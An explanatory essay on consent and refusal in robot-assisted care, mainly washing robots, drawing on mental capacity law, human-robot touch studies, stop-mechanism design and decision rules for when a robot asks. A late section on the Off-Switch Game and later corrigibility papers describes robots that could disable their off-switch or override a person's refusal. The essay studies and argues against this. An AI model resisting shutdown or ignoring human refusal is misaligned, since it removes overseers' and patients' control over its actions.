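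Holm (2024), a bioethicist, has proposed a right to refuse AI involvement or receive "human only" care, an idea developed with Thomas Ploug, a professor of data and AI ethics. They defend refusing AI in diagnosis and treatment planning on three grounds: doctors help patients form and act on their own values, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and patients may reasonably worry about what the spread of AI will do to society, even if the system used in their care works perfectly. The right is still mostly a proposal. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* finds that neither EU nor Council of Europe law explicitly gives patients a right to refuse automated medical decisions.

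In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) distinguish between asking a clinic not to use AI, which is a negative claim, and asking it to provide a different service, which is a positive claim on its staff, time and equipment. They find the positive claim harder to justify, and doubt that a patient's refusal obliges a clinic to run a complete parallel service without AI.

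But their subject is language models that help doctors think, and they grant that patients have stronger claims over what happens to their bodies than over a doctor's reasoning tools. That supports a firmer right to refuse a washing robot than a doctor's language model. The robot is also easier to refuse in practice, because staff can keep it out of the room, whereas a language model may be built into much of a clinic's software.

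The man's right to refuse washing by a robot means little unless he also has a right to be washed by someone else. If nobody else washes him, he will soon have to accept the robot. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* similarly holds that a right to refuse is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists. One respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, worried that people might lose the skills to do the work once AI became normal. Caregivers could lose the skill of washing people in the same way, so they would need to keep doing it regularly.

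In a hypothetical home where 40 residents each need a 20-minute wash every day, washing everyone by hand takes 13 hours and 20 minutes of staff time. If ten residents refuse the robot, washing them by hand takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If all ten want to be finished within the two hours before breakfast, the home needs two caregivers. But it has to keep some of this capacity anyway, because robots break down and residents change their minds halfway through. Honoring refusals therefore adds less to the budget than the full cost of that staff time.

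The home should also compare waiting times between residents who accept the robot and those who refuse it. If the first group has received care by eight and the second waits until noon, the home is penalizing refusal, whatever its official policy.

Depending on others can also help someone decide. On a *relational* view of autonomy, people develop and exercise their ability to run their own lives through relationships, so the man doesn't automatically gain autonomy when a robot lets him manage without a caregiver. If he used to talk over his plans with the caregiver during the wash, he may lose conversations that helped him work out what he wanted. But if his daughter has been washing him, the robot may let her be his daughter again rather than his caregiver, and he may find it easier to disagree with her once he no longer depends on her for washing.

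The relational view can also be misused. Relatives who help someone decide can end up deciding for him and calling it support, so a caregiver should sometimes ask him what he wants when the relatives are not there.

### The law in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions on behalf of people aged 16 and over who cannot make those decisions themselves. Caregivers must start by assuming that a person has capacity. He lacks it for a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain leaves him unable to do any one of four things:

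- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it
- communicate a decision by any means

The test of mental capacity applies to one decision at a time, so a man who can't manage his bank account may still be able to choose between a robot and a nurse. He can have capacity even if he needs pictures to understand the choice, forgets the explanation soon afterward or chooses unwisely.

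Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them decide have failed. This help is called *supported decision-making*. A caregiver might turn off the television, show the person the robot and the cloth, and ask at the time of day when they are most alert.

If he still can't decide, whoever acts for him must act in his *best interests*, which cover more than his health. That person must consider his past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything he wrote while he had capacity, along with his beliefs and values. They should also consult his caregivers and others interested in his welfare where practicable, and consider whether something less restrictive would work. The Act does not rank these factors, so neither his earlier signature nor his push this morning automatically settles the decision.

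A person can choose a decision-maker in advance by granting a *lasting power of attorney* for personal welfare. The attorney can decide about care once the person loses capacity, but must act in that person's best interests. Relatives without this power don't automatically get the final say.

The Act protects a caregiver from liability for washing a man who can't consent, but she is still liable for negligence. She must first take reasonable steps to check his capacity. When she acts, she must also reasonably believe that he lacks it and that the wash is in his best interests. A robot can't hold a reasonable belief, so a person has to. A caregiver who starts the robot and leaves therefore seems to have a weak claim to this protection if he begins fighting it ten minutes later.

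The standard is higher for restraint. Section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* defines restraint as using or threatening force to do something a person resists, or restricting the person's movement, whether or not they resist. A caregiver must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and it must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. An attorney must meet the same conditions to authorize restraint. Restraint can be quite mild, and the Act's official notes include fastening someone's seat belt as an example. The washing robot's second arm might therefore restrain a man who lies quietly, if it holds his leg so that he can't move it.

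Objections carry more weight in research than in ordinary care. Under section 33 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, researchers may not do anything to a participant who lacks capacity if he appears to object, unless they intend it to protect him from harm or to reduce pain or discomfort. If he indicates in any way that he wants to leave the study, they must withdraw him without delay. So if a man says "no" but lies still, a researcher testing the robot would normally have to stop, while a caregiver using it in ordinary care could treat his "no" as one factor among several. Care homes should follow the research rule too, at least while they are learning how their residents react to the robot.

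The Mental Capacity Act's two official codes of practice date from 2007 and 2009 and have never been revised. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* describes them as out of date in significant ways. The UK Supreme Court clarified the definition of deprivation of liberty on June 2, 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty* (2026). Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) discusses a later case about people who are not deprived of their liberty and what their human right to private life requires. Who sees and touches a naked resident is a matter of private life, so care homes should keep track of these cases even if they deprive no one of liberty.

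### Anesthesia, childhood and emergencies

A patient under anesthesia can't change her mind, and a twitch during the operation isn't evidence of her wishes, so she has to make her decisions beforehand. If she says "I've changed my mind" before the anesthetic takes effect, the team should stop and talk to her. The Act also covers temporary incapacity, and anyone deciding for her must consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when. If a surgical robot proposes a step she didn't agree to and the step can safely wait, the surgeon should ask her after she wakes. If it can't wait, the surgeon decides according to her best interests, taking into account anything she said earlier.

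The Act's powers over care don't cover children under 16. Parents usually decide for a young child, guided by the child's welfare. However, English law allows a child under 16 to consent to treatment if she understands it well enough. A toddler has no legal right to refuse a bath, but her crying is a reason to stop and find out what is wrong.

Adults should be equally careful about a child's "yes." *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites research by Vollmer and colleagues in which children conformed to a group of robots, while adults tended to resist. Berzuk and colleagues, discussing a Nao robot for autistic children, point out that explaining the robot to the parents may not help the child. They add that children tell robots secrets they wouldn't tell an adult. A parent or caregiver, rather than the robot, should therefore find out whether a child minds being touched.

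In an emergency, caregivers may have to act before they know what the person wants. If a confused man spills drain cleaner on his arm, someone should rinse it off at once, even if he objects. Running late with morning washes is not an emergency. Care England's *Care Planning Tool* advises staff who restrain someone in an emergency to do so as briefly and as little as possible, until they can assess the person's capacity, and to record their decision afterward. Even if an attorney objects, staff can do what they reasonably believe is necessary to prevent a serious deterioration while they seek a court's decision. However, the Act's protection for caregivers doesn't override a valid advance decision to refuse treatment.

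### A man who agreed last year and now pushes the arm away

Suppose the man now has dementia. Last year, when he could still decide, he agreed to let a robot wash him, including his chest. He wrote that he would rather be naked in front of a machine than in front of a stranger. This morning he pushes the robot's arm away as it reaches his chest, and shouts. He doesn't seem to know what it is. He is sweaty, but his skin is healthy.

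The main reason to continue is what he wrote. He understood the choice then, and the reason he gave reflects how he has always felt about privacy. If the robot stops, a stranger may have to wash him, which is what he wanted to avoid. The push may also just mean that the cloth was cold. And if every push ends the wash, he could go unwashed for days and develop sores.

The case for stopping is stronger. He agreed to let a robot wash him, but didn't say that it should carry on while he fought it. He may not have imagined that he would one day find it frightening. His fear is real whether or not he remembers the agreement, and a struggle with a machine could tear his skin. Stopping would do almost no harm, because washing off sweat can wait an hour.

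The law supports the same conclusion. The Act does not make his earlier consent binding, so his statement and his push are both evidence of his wishes. Continuing would mean using force against his resistance. The Act permits that only to prevent harm, and leaving his chest sweaty this morning is unlikely to harm him.

The robot should therefore retreat safely as soon as it detects the push, without trying to work out whether he means it. The caregiver then decides what to do next, and can check whether he is in pain, whether the water is cold and whether he has the capacity to decide. If he has capacity, she should accept his refusal. If he doesn't, she might try again later or offer to wash him by hand. His statement should guide how she does this. Because he cared about privacy, she can choose someone he knows to wash him and keep him covered except for the part being washed.

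If he keeps pushing the robot away over several mornings, someone needs to decide whether the home should go on offering it. If he has a welfare attorney whose authority covers his care, the attorney should decide. Otherwise, the person responsible for his care should decide after consulting his family and the staff who know him. If they can't agree, they can take the dispute to the Court of Protection. Neither the robot nor its manufacturer should decide, and his daughter can't order the robot to hold him down, even if she is his attorney.

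If he has feces on broken skin, however, leaving it there could cause an infection, so brief restraint may be lawful if gentler attempts fail. A person should do this by hand, without the robot, because she has to judge from second to second whether the force is still necessary.

He might instead hit caregivers who try to wash him but seem calm when the robot does it. The robot may then be the less restrictive option and in his best interests, even though he can't consent to it. A caregiver should stay with him during the wash anyway, since he may be lying still because he is frightened.

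## Noticing permission and refusal during contact

A man who agreed to a wash may no longer want it once the robot is touching him. He agreed based on how he expected the wash to feel, and he may find that his shoulder hurts when the robot lifts his arm. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, note that people can revoke consent at any time, so the robot has to keep looking for signs of refusal until it has let go of him.

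### Kinds of consent and their signs

Sarathy and colleagues take their categories from the law of intentional torts, under which people can claim damages for deliberate wrongs such as unwanted touching. They use the law as a guide to everyday manners too, and many of their examples involve waiters. Applied to a wash, the categories look like this:

| Kind of consent | What it means | In a wash |
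|---|---|---|
| Actual, express | The person is willing and says so | "Yes, do my back" |
| Actual, inferred | The person is willing, and their conduct shows it | He holds his arm out to the cloth |
| Apparent | The person has not consented, but the other party reasonably believes they have | He stretches a stiff arm, and the robot takes it as an offer |
| Presumed | The other party knows the person has not consented, but reasonably believes they would if asked | The robot catches him as he slides off the bed |
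| Constructive | The law allows a minor act even if the person objects, because a reasonable person would agree | None that a robot should rely on |
| Reluctant | The person goes along with it unwillingly | He says "I suppose so" and turns to the wall |

Inferred and apparent consent look the same on the robot's cameras because the man's arm is stretched out in both cases, but they are very different for the man. Sarathy and colleagues, like Singh, hold that a touch without actual consent is still wrong, even if a reasonable mistake excuses it.

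Presumed consent mostly applies in emergencies, and anyone who relies on it needs an extra legal justification. Sarathy and colleagues ask whether robots should ever presume consent, and whether designers should limit this to a few specific actions. Catching a falling man seems a reasonable action to allow a washing robot. Constructive consent is more dangerous because it overrides a refusal. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a police officer who makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident, but a routine wash involves nothing comparable.

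Reluctant consent may be enough in law, but Sarathy and colleagues argue that it should still change what the other party does. They describe a taxi passenger whose driver takes her through a part of town she associates with past trauma. She says nothing, and the only signs of her discomfort might be looking away from the window or closing her eyes. A considerate driver would try another route. Likewise, if the man being washed turns to the wall, the robot should pause and call the caregiver, who can find out what is wrong.

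Sarathy and colleagues also classify the signs by whether they grant consent, deny it, revoke it, withhold it for now ("not yet") or attach a condition ("only if the water's warmer"). The same word can belong to different categories depending on when he says it. "No" denies consent if the cloth is still in the air and revokes it if the cloth is already on his skin.

The robot also has to work out what a sign refers to. If one of its arms is holding up the man's leg while the other washes his foot, "no" could refer to the holding or the washing. The robot should assume he means both.

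Some evidence of permission comes from objects and customs rather than the person. For example, a waiter may take a plate because the knife and fork lie side by side. But custom is a poor guide to whether a care home resident agrees to be washed, because staff wash nearly everyone there and custom would always suggest permission.

### A robot that wiped people's arms

*An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013) reports what happened when a robot touched people who weren't expecting it. The experiment took place at Georgia Tech, and the analysis covers 56 students aged 18 to 29, most of them studying engineering. Each lay on a hospital bed beside Cody, a two-armed robot. The experimenter told them that Cody would mimic nursing tasks by gesturing and that there was a risk of undesirable contact, but not that the robot would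 touch anyone deliberately.

The robot Cody lowered a towel-covered hand onto each student's forearm, wiped about 14 centimeters along it and back, and lifted the hand away. The average force was 2.4 N, roughly the weight of a large apple. Chen and colleagues kept the movement the same for everyone but varied two things about what Cody said, with 14 students in each of the four combinations.

The first was the stated purpose of the touch. Half the students heard that Cody was cleaning their arm, which is *instrumental touch*, or touch that does a task. The other half heard "Everything will be all right, you are doing well," which presented the wipe as *affective touch*, meant to comfort or express feeling. Ten of the 28 students in the comfort group agreed that they would have preferred Cody not to touch them, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning group. The physical touch was identical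 in both groups, so the difference came from the stated purpose.

The second was whether Cody spoke before or after touching the arm. Chen and colleagues expected people to prefer a warning, but responses on nine of the 11 measures leaned toward no warning. The students who heard Cody speak first reported more arousal and less positive mood, and more strongly preferred that Cody not touch them.

The evidence for this surprising result is fairly weak. The researchers tested 11 measures, some of which would probably differ by chance, and only the higher arousal remained statistically significant after they corrected for this. Higher arousal also doesn't necessarily mean dislike, since anyone might become more alert on learning that a machine is about to rub their arm.

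Cody had been silent for minutes before it gave its spoken warning, and three of the warned students said its voice startled them. One called it a "thundering voice." Sweat readings from 40 students suggest that arousal rose by a similar amount whether Cody spoke first or reached first, so the reach may also have served as a warning. Eleven of the students who had no spoken warning said they would have liked one.

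The comfort group's "warning" also never mentioned touch, and was just the same reassurance given earlier. So only 14 of the 28 students in the warning condition heard that the robot was going to rub their arm. The experiment gives good reason to make warnings quieter and less abrupt. It gives little reason to leave them out, and people who don't know that a touch is coming can't refuse it beforehand.

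Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022), in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, found a similar preference for practical touch. They showed 163 people online two videos, one of a robot taking a 24-year-old male patient's temperature and one of it comforting him about his migraines. Participants who saw versions in which the robot touched him rated the appropriateness of the touch at 7.32 out of 9 for the temperature check and 4.50 for the comforting pat, which several called "creepy."

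These participants judged what a robot did to somebody else. Their ratings can help a designer choose default settings, but they don't show whether a particular patient agrees. By default, a washing robot shouldn't pat or stroke anyone to comfort them. A patient who has agreed to a wash has agreed only to instrumental touch, and a caregiver should ask separately about any other kind.

### Liking a touch and agreeing to it

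All 56 students in Chen and colleagues' study let Cody wipe their arm a second time. This is better evidence of consent than their reaction to the first wipe, because by then they knew what would happen. But they may have felt they should finish the experiment. They were also in a less positive mood after the second wipe, though the long waits and repeated questionnaires may explain that.

In a newer study, the robot left it to the person to make contact. Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, had 24 healthy people aged 68 to 88 walk along a hospital corridor beside a humanoid robot that an experimenter controlled remotely. Each person walked in four ways: without contact, holding the robot's wrist, linking arms with it, and resting a forearm on its forearm. For the three kinds of contact, the robot offered its arm, asked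 the person to take it and waited until they did.

| | Overall rating (out of 10) | Median force |
|---|---|---|
| Forearm on forearm | 8.92 | 14.3 N |
| No contact | 8.62 | 1.2 N (measurement error) |
| Holding the wrist | 8.46 | 9.0 N |
| Linking arms | 7.42 | 5.9 N |

Leven and colleagues conclude that older adults prefer gentle, stable touch to walking without contact. The overall ratings support this only weakly, because walking without contact came a close second. The result for linking arms is more useful. Participants found the position uncomfortable and often pretended to link arms without fully touching the robot. On camera, they would have appeared to cooperate, although they were avoiding part of the contact.

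The stress measurements don't fully match the ratings either. Skin readings suggested slightly more stress when people rested a forearm on the robot than when they walked without contact, yet resting a forearm got the highest rating. The difference appeared only when Leven and colleagues compared the readings with those from sitting down, and the robot's warm surface may have affected the sensors. A washing robot that treated every rise in such a signal as a refusal would often be wrong.

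Everyone in the study tried all four ways of walking, so it doesn't show how many would have chosen contact. In an earlier nursing home study cited by Leven and colleagues, participants did have a choice, and three of the four declined to touch the robot. Four people are too few to generalize from, but people may give good ratings to a touch they wouldn't have chosen.

A touch can also benefit someone who hasn't agreed to it. Willemse and van Erp (2018), in *Social Touch in Human–Robot Interaction*, had 67 people watch a scary film next to a small robot that spoke soothing words. The robot also touched about half of them, and those people had weaker physical stress responses and felt closer to it. A washing robot that detected the same calming effect in the man would have evidence that the touch relaxed him, but not that he had agreed to it. Someone can also dislike having a wound cleaned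 and still fully consent to it.

The robot should therefore treat signs of pleasure and distress differently. If the man relaxes while it washes his back, that does not give it permission to move on to his chest. If he grimaces, it should pause, even though he agreed to have his back washed and may still want it done.

### Announcing the next touch

People can refuse a touch before it happens only if they know where it will land. *Mirror Skin* (Wagmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes covering a robot with a display that shows them where. If the robot is about to touch a person's left forearm with its right hand, a live, outlined image of that forearm appears on the robot's hand. A small portrait of the robot or the person shows which of them is supposed to start the contact.

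Twelve people aged 22 to 31 tried it in virtual reality, where the robot always stopped before touching them. They had to work out as quickly as possible who would touch whom, and where:

| What the robot used | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures and gaze | 82% | 5.1 seconds |
| Mirror Skin while moving | 94% | 2.9 seconds |
| Mirror Skin before moving | 97% | 2.3 seconds |

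When the robot used gestures and gaze to show where it was about to touch, people struggled to tell neighboring parts of the arm apart. This matters for washing because people can feel quite differently about being touched on neighboring parts of their body. Timing also matters because an arm moving at 0.25 meters per second covers more than half a meter in 2.3 seconds, so the robot should show where it is going and then wait before moving.

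Mirror Skin would need changes for the man in bed. He may be lying on his side or have poor eyesight, and Wagmann and colleagues acknowledge that older and visually impaired people may find the display hard to interpret. The robot's body can also block the view. A live picture of his groin on a robot's hand could be more humiliating than the wash. If the robot quietly said "your left leg next," then reached slowly and paused just short of his skin, he would get most of the same information.

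Mirror Skin also gives the person no way to respond. Wagmann and colleagues suggest that a future version could let the robot reject a person's touch and redirect it to a safer spot. They don't describe a way for the person to do the same with the robot's touch, although the person needs it more than the robot does.

### Ways to refuse

Speech is the most natural way to refuse, and the robot should respond to "no," "ow" and "get off" as well as "stop." But running water can drown out a weak voice, and a stroke can slur speech. A button avoids both problems if the person being washed can reach it and press it with a wet hand. It should click and light up so the person knows it has worked.

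*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes professional dancers improvising in close contact with robot arms. Once, someone replayed a recorded movement on the wrong arm while a dancer was leaning back on cushions nearby with her prostheses off. As the arm moved strangely, the dancer drew in her arms and glanced at the operator holding the stop button, and the person at the computer stood up with a worried noise. Nobody spoke, and these signs built up over about ten seconds before the operator pressed the button, with the robot arm close to the dancer's thigh. The operator was then unsure whether she had pressed it properly. The cushions were there for safety but may have made it harder for the dancer to get away.

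A robot that could read glances and tense shoulders might have stopped sooner. But in another improvisation, the robot's arm bumped a dancer's back while the button operator looked distressed, and the dancer later described it as one of her nicest moments with the robot. The operator's face would have been misleading. The robot should give more weight to the reactions of the person it is touching than to those of anyone watching, though a caregiver must always be able to stop it.

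Force sensors can detect a push, but a push is easy to misread. The older walkers rested on the robot with a median force of 14.3 N when they were comfortable, and a frail man might push it away with less than that. Cody's controller kept its force between 1 and 3 N by moving the hand up or down, and ended the touch only if the force exceeded 30 N. If a student had pushed the hand up gently, it would probably have yielded and then come back down once the pushing stopped. This response helps the hand follow the curve of an arm, but it is unacceptable when someone is refusing contact. A washing robot has to consider the direction and timing of a push, and must not return after one until the man has agreed.

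Many people who can neither speak nor push can still control a blink, a puff of breath into a tube, a slight turn of the head or the twitch of one muscle. A caregiver should find the person's most reliable signal and test it before every wash, in the position the person will be in. An eye tracker doesn't work while a cloth covers the person's face, and a robot arm can block its view at any time.

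When a person's signals are weak or tiring to give, it may be safer for the robot to touch him only while he keeps giving a signal, such as light pressure on a switch, and to retreat when the signal ends. The wash then also stops if he falls asleep, faints or loses his grip. Industrial robots have used a similar switch for years, often with three positions, so that both letting go and clenching in panic stop the machine. But holding a switch for twenty minutes is tiring, and a muscle spasm could keep it pressed. If nobody can find a reliable signal, a robot should not wash him unless a caregiver who knows him watches throughout.

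### What happens after "stop"

The robot can't stop the moment the man refuses. Suppose its hand is moving at 0.25 meters per second, and it takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the refusal and begin to brake:

0.25 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.10 m

The hand travels another 10 centimeters, enough to get from the lower belly to the groin. Braking at 2 meters per second squared adds 0.25² / (2 × 2), or about 1.6 centimeters. The hand also keeps moving during the time the man needs to notice the touch and react.

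The simplest remedy is to slow down. To travel no more than 2 centimeters during the 0.4-second delay, the hand can move at most 5 centimeters per second. Cody wiped at about 4 centimeters per second. The robot could move faster across the man's back and slow down near any region he hasn't agreed to have touched.

Stopping is not always the right response. A robot may have just put a needle into a vein at the elbow when the patient says "stop" and flinches. If the robot freezes while the arm moves, the needle's tip can tear the vein or hit a nerve. Snatching the needle out at an angle can also tear the vein, and if the robot withdraws it while the tourniquet is still tight, more blood will leak under the skin.

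To retreat safely, the robot stops pushing the needle in and lets the needle holder move with the arm. It then releases the tourniquet, draws the needle out along the path it went in, and presses a pad on the spot. This takes a few seconds, during which the robot is touching someone who has withdrawn consent. The continued contact is justified because ending it faster would hurt more, but the robot may do only what is needed to end it. It must not finish filling the tube, even if only a few drops are missing.

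How a robot should stop washing someone depends on what it is doing at the time. If the cloth is resting on an arm, the robot can lift it straight off. If the robot is holding a man on his side near the edge of the bed, it may have to keep supporting him until a caregiver arrives, and it should tell him so.

This is also a reason to have two separate controls. When the dancers' operator pressed the emergency stop, the power went off and the arm locked in place. A malfunctioning robot should stop this way because nobody should rely on it to retreat carefully, but a working robot that locked while gripping a man's leg would trap him. The man's button should therefore start the retreat, and the caregiver should have a second button that cuts the power. The arms also need to be movable by hand without power so that she can free him.

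Benford and colleagues criticize sudden freezing for another reason. Their robot arms locked without warning whenever a dancer moved them too fast, which kept the dancers from learning where the limit was. They recommend that a robot increase its resistance as it approaches a limit. That would help someone guiding an arm, but an arm that someone is pushing away should become easier to move.

### Missed refusals and false alarms

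No detector will catch every refusal. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 contacts and people refuse 20 of them. Its detector catches 95% of refusals, and also reports a refusal in 5% of the contacts that people accept:

| | Robot stops | Robot continues |
|---|---|---|
| 20 refused contacts | 19 | 1 |
| 980 accepted contacts | 49 | 931 |

The robot misses one refusal and stops wrongly 49 times. Although it is 95% accurate, only 19 of its 68 stops (28%) follow a real refusal. If each stroke of the cloth counts as a contact and a wash takes 200 strokes, the man will sit through about ten false stops per wash. He may get cold and irritated, and the staff may be tempted to switch the detector off.

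Engineers can usually reduce missed refusals by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Suppose people refuse 20 of every 1,000 contacts, and a robot catches 95% of those refusals but raises false alarms in 5% of the other contacts. It misses one refusal and stops wrongly 49 times. If a more sensitive setting raises those rates to 99% and 15%, the robot misses only 0.2 refusals per 1,000 contacts but stops wrongly 147 times. That is 98 more false stops to catch 0.8 more refusals, or roughly 120 for each additional refusal caught.

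Whether that is worth it depends on how disruptive a false stop is. If the robot only lifts the cloth for five seconds, 120 false stops take ten minutes, spread over many washes. That delay seems acceptable if it prevents one unwanted touch to the groin, but perhaps not if it prevents only one extra stroke on a forearm that the man was happy to have washed a moment ago. With a needle, each false stop may mean another puncture, so the blood-drawing robot should be most sensitive just before the needle goes in, when stopping does almost no harm. Once the needle is in, the robot should still retreat at any clear refusal, but if a twitch is ambiguous, it is better to hold the needle steady relative to the arm and alert the supervisor.

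A needless pause does less harm than an unwanted touch, so designers of washing robots should generally accept more false stops and focus on making each one short and comfortable.

A detector that catches 95% of refusals may still miss every refusal from a particular person. Of 20 refusals, for example, it may catch the 19 from people who shout or push hard and miss the one from a man with Parkinson's disease, whose push looks like a tremor. A care home should therefore check that the detector recognizes each resident's own way of refusing, and use a different signal or a human caregiver for anyone whose refusals it misses.

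## Working out when the robot should ask

A washing robot can't ask about every stroke, and each question takes some of the man's attention and effort. Designers can weigh that burden against the harm of guessing wrong.

### A rule for asking

Suppose the robot has washed the man's arm and could wash his armpit next, which he hasn't mentioned. The probability that he would welcome this is p, in which case it is worth 1 to him. If it is unwelcome, it does him harm H on the same scale. Asking him first subtracts c, and leaving the armpit alone is worth 0.

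- Acting without asking is worth p − (1 − p)H.
- Asking, and acting only if he says yes, is worth p − c, provided he answers truthfully.

When acting would otherwise be the best choice, the robot should ask if

(1 − p)H > c

The robot should ask if it expects guessing to do more harm than asking would. If it would otherwise do nothing, it should ask whenever p is greater than c.

Suppose the robot is 97% sure that a touch is welcome. Count the good of a welcome touch as 1, the harm of an unwelcome one as 30, and the nuisance of a question as 0.1. Acting without asking is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 30 = 0.07, while asking first is worth 0.97 − 0.1 = 0.87, so the robot should ask even though it is almost certainly right. It would need to be about 99.7% sure before it could skip the question. For a change from long strokes to short ones, the harm of a mistake might be only 0.5. If the robot is 90%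 sure the change is welcome, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is less than the nuisance of asking, so it should make the change without asking.

People don't always answer truthfully. If a fifth of those who don't want the touch say yes out of politeness, the robot touches them anyway, which lowers the value of asking by another 0.03 × 0.2 × 30 = 0.18, to 0.69. This is still far more than the value of guessing. Making it easy to say no could recover up to 0.18, which is more than the penalty for asking.

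Nobody can measure H precisely, and the result depends on it. With H at 3 instead of 30, the expected harm would be 0.09 and the robot would go ahead without asking. The man should therefore have a say in where each part of his body falls on the designers' scale. The calculation suits only choices where inferred consent could be enough. The robot should ask about his chest, groin and buttocks whatever the result.

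### The off-switch game

The asking rule is closely related to a well-known result about why a machine might let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

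If the person always picks what is better for them, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives. If they allow the act, the robot learns that the act is good and carries it out, and if they switch the robot off, they prevent harm. Waiting is strictly better if, as far as the robot can tell, the act could be either good or harmful.

The gain from waiting is the smaller of the expected benefit from the cases where the act is good and the expected harm from the cases where it is bad. For the armpit these are 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 and 0.03 × 30 = 0.90, so the gain is 0.90, which is the (1 − p)H term in the asking rule. The game has no penalty for asking. Subtracting the rule's penalty of 0.1 gives 0.80, the difference between the value of asking (0.87) and the value of acting without asking (0.07).

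The robot gains by letting the person choose only because the choice reveals something about what they want. If the man pressed the switch at random, the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. This model fits politeness poorly, because a polite person may say yes to a touch they will hate. Setting the formula so that a fifth of unwilling people accept a harm of 30 would also mean that willing people refuse about half the time.

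An overconfident robot loses the benefit of asking. If its software reports 99.9% when the true figure is 97%, it calculates an expected harm of 0.03, skips the question and loses 0.80 on average. It may not discover the error, because it never hears the answers. Making the robot doubt everything would leave it too hesitant to be useful.

Applying the game to consent has a more serious problem, which is that it can give a robot a reason to ignore a refusal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. They add that this reasoning doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. But a robot that wrongly concluded the man was confused would have the same reason to ignore him that the car has for ignoring the toddler. The game is a good guide to when a robot should ask, but not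 to how it should treat a refusal, which has to be binding however sure the robot is.

Later work has changed several of the game's assumptions:

- *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot must be uncertain about their wishes or it will disable its switch.
- *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the person and the machine see different things. Surprisingly, giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less. A designer who gives the man a camera view of his own back can't assume that the robot will then wait for him more often.
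- *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) aims to guarantee that a machine accepts shutdown. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), it does this by putting the machine's goals in a strict order, and the machine doesn't have to be unsure what people want. This suits a washing robot better, because obeying a refusal can rank above finishing the wash.

### Setting the threshold with past cases

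The asking rule needs a value for p, and a robot's own confidence is often a bad estimate of it. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets the threshold using past cases whose right answers are known. The robot keeps every option that those cases can't rule out, and asks if more than one remains. With invented numbers, it could work like this:

1. Engineers collect 99 requests from people being washed and record what each person meant.
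2. For each request, they note how much confidence the robot gave to the right option.
3. They accept an error rate of 10% and find the confidence that the right option reached in 90 of the 99 cases. Suppose this is 0.25.
4. When a new request comes in, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.25.

If the man says "now the other one," the robot might assign a probability of 0.55 to his left arm, 0.30 to his left leg and 0.15 to everything else. Two options remain, so it asks, "Your arm or your leg?" If it assigned 0.85 to the arm, it would start washing.

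The method works because a new request that resembles the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being in the top 90. This holds even if the robot's confidence scores are poor, though the robot will then ask more often. But 99 cases can't guarantee an error rate below 1 in 100. In the armpit example, only about 1 error in 300 is acceptable, so the method would need at least 299 cases.

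Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, brought this method to robots that plan with language models. Their system, KnowNo, has the model suggest four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here." If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are a plastic bowl and a metal one, KnowNo can ask which bowl they mean. Two of the tests used real robots:

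| | Sorting toy food | Office kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Chose the right plan | 76% | 87% |
| Completed the task | 74% | 76% |
| Asked for help | 58% of steps | 67% of tasks |
| Completed the task with no help allowed | 38% | 51% |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing a plan, and asked less often than a simpler method that planned equally well. In the kitchen, though, it completed far fewer tasks than it planned correctly. Its guarantee assumes the robot can carry out whatever it chooses, so it would not cover a robot that correctly chose the man's forearm and then slipped onto his elbow.

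The guarantee is also an average over all cases, including those where the robot asked. In the kitchen, the plan was wrong in about 13 of every 100 tasks, and the robot acted without asking in 33. All 13 errors could fall among those 33. Someone buying a washing robot should find out how often it is wrong when it acts without asking, because the person being washed has no chance to prevent those mistakes.

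### Asking less often

Researchers have since tried to get the same reliability with fewer questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) retrain the language model, penalizing it when a wrong option stays on the list with the right one. They report substantially fewer requests for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has the model first list what the person might mean and how likely each meaning is, which also reduces needless questions. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) bases the threshold on whether whole tasks succeed, because a small early mistake can ruin later steps.

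A robot that asks less often can also succeed less often. *AmbiK* (2025) compared several methods on KnowNo's own data. KnowNo asked in 85% of cases and succeeded in 79%. LAP asked in 31% and succeeded in 17%, while LofreeCP asked in 27% and succeeded in 14%.

*ENCP* (2026) shows the tradeoff most clearly, using a simulated agent that follows written directions through buildings:

| Asked for help | Reached the goal |
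|---|---|
| Never | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
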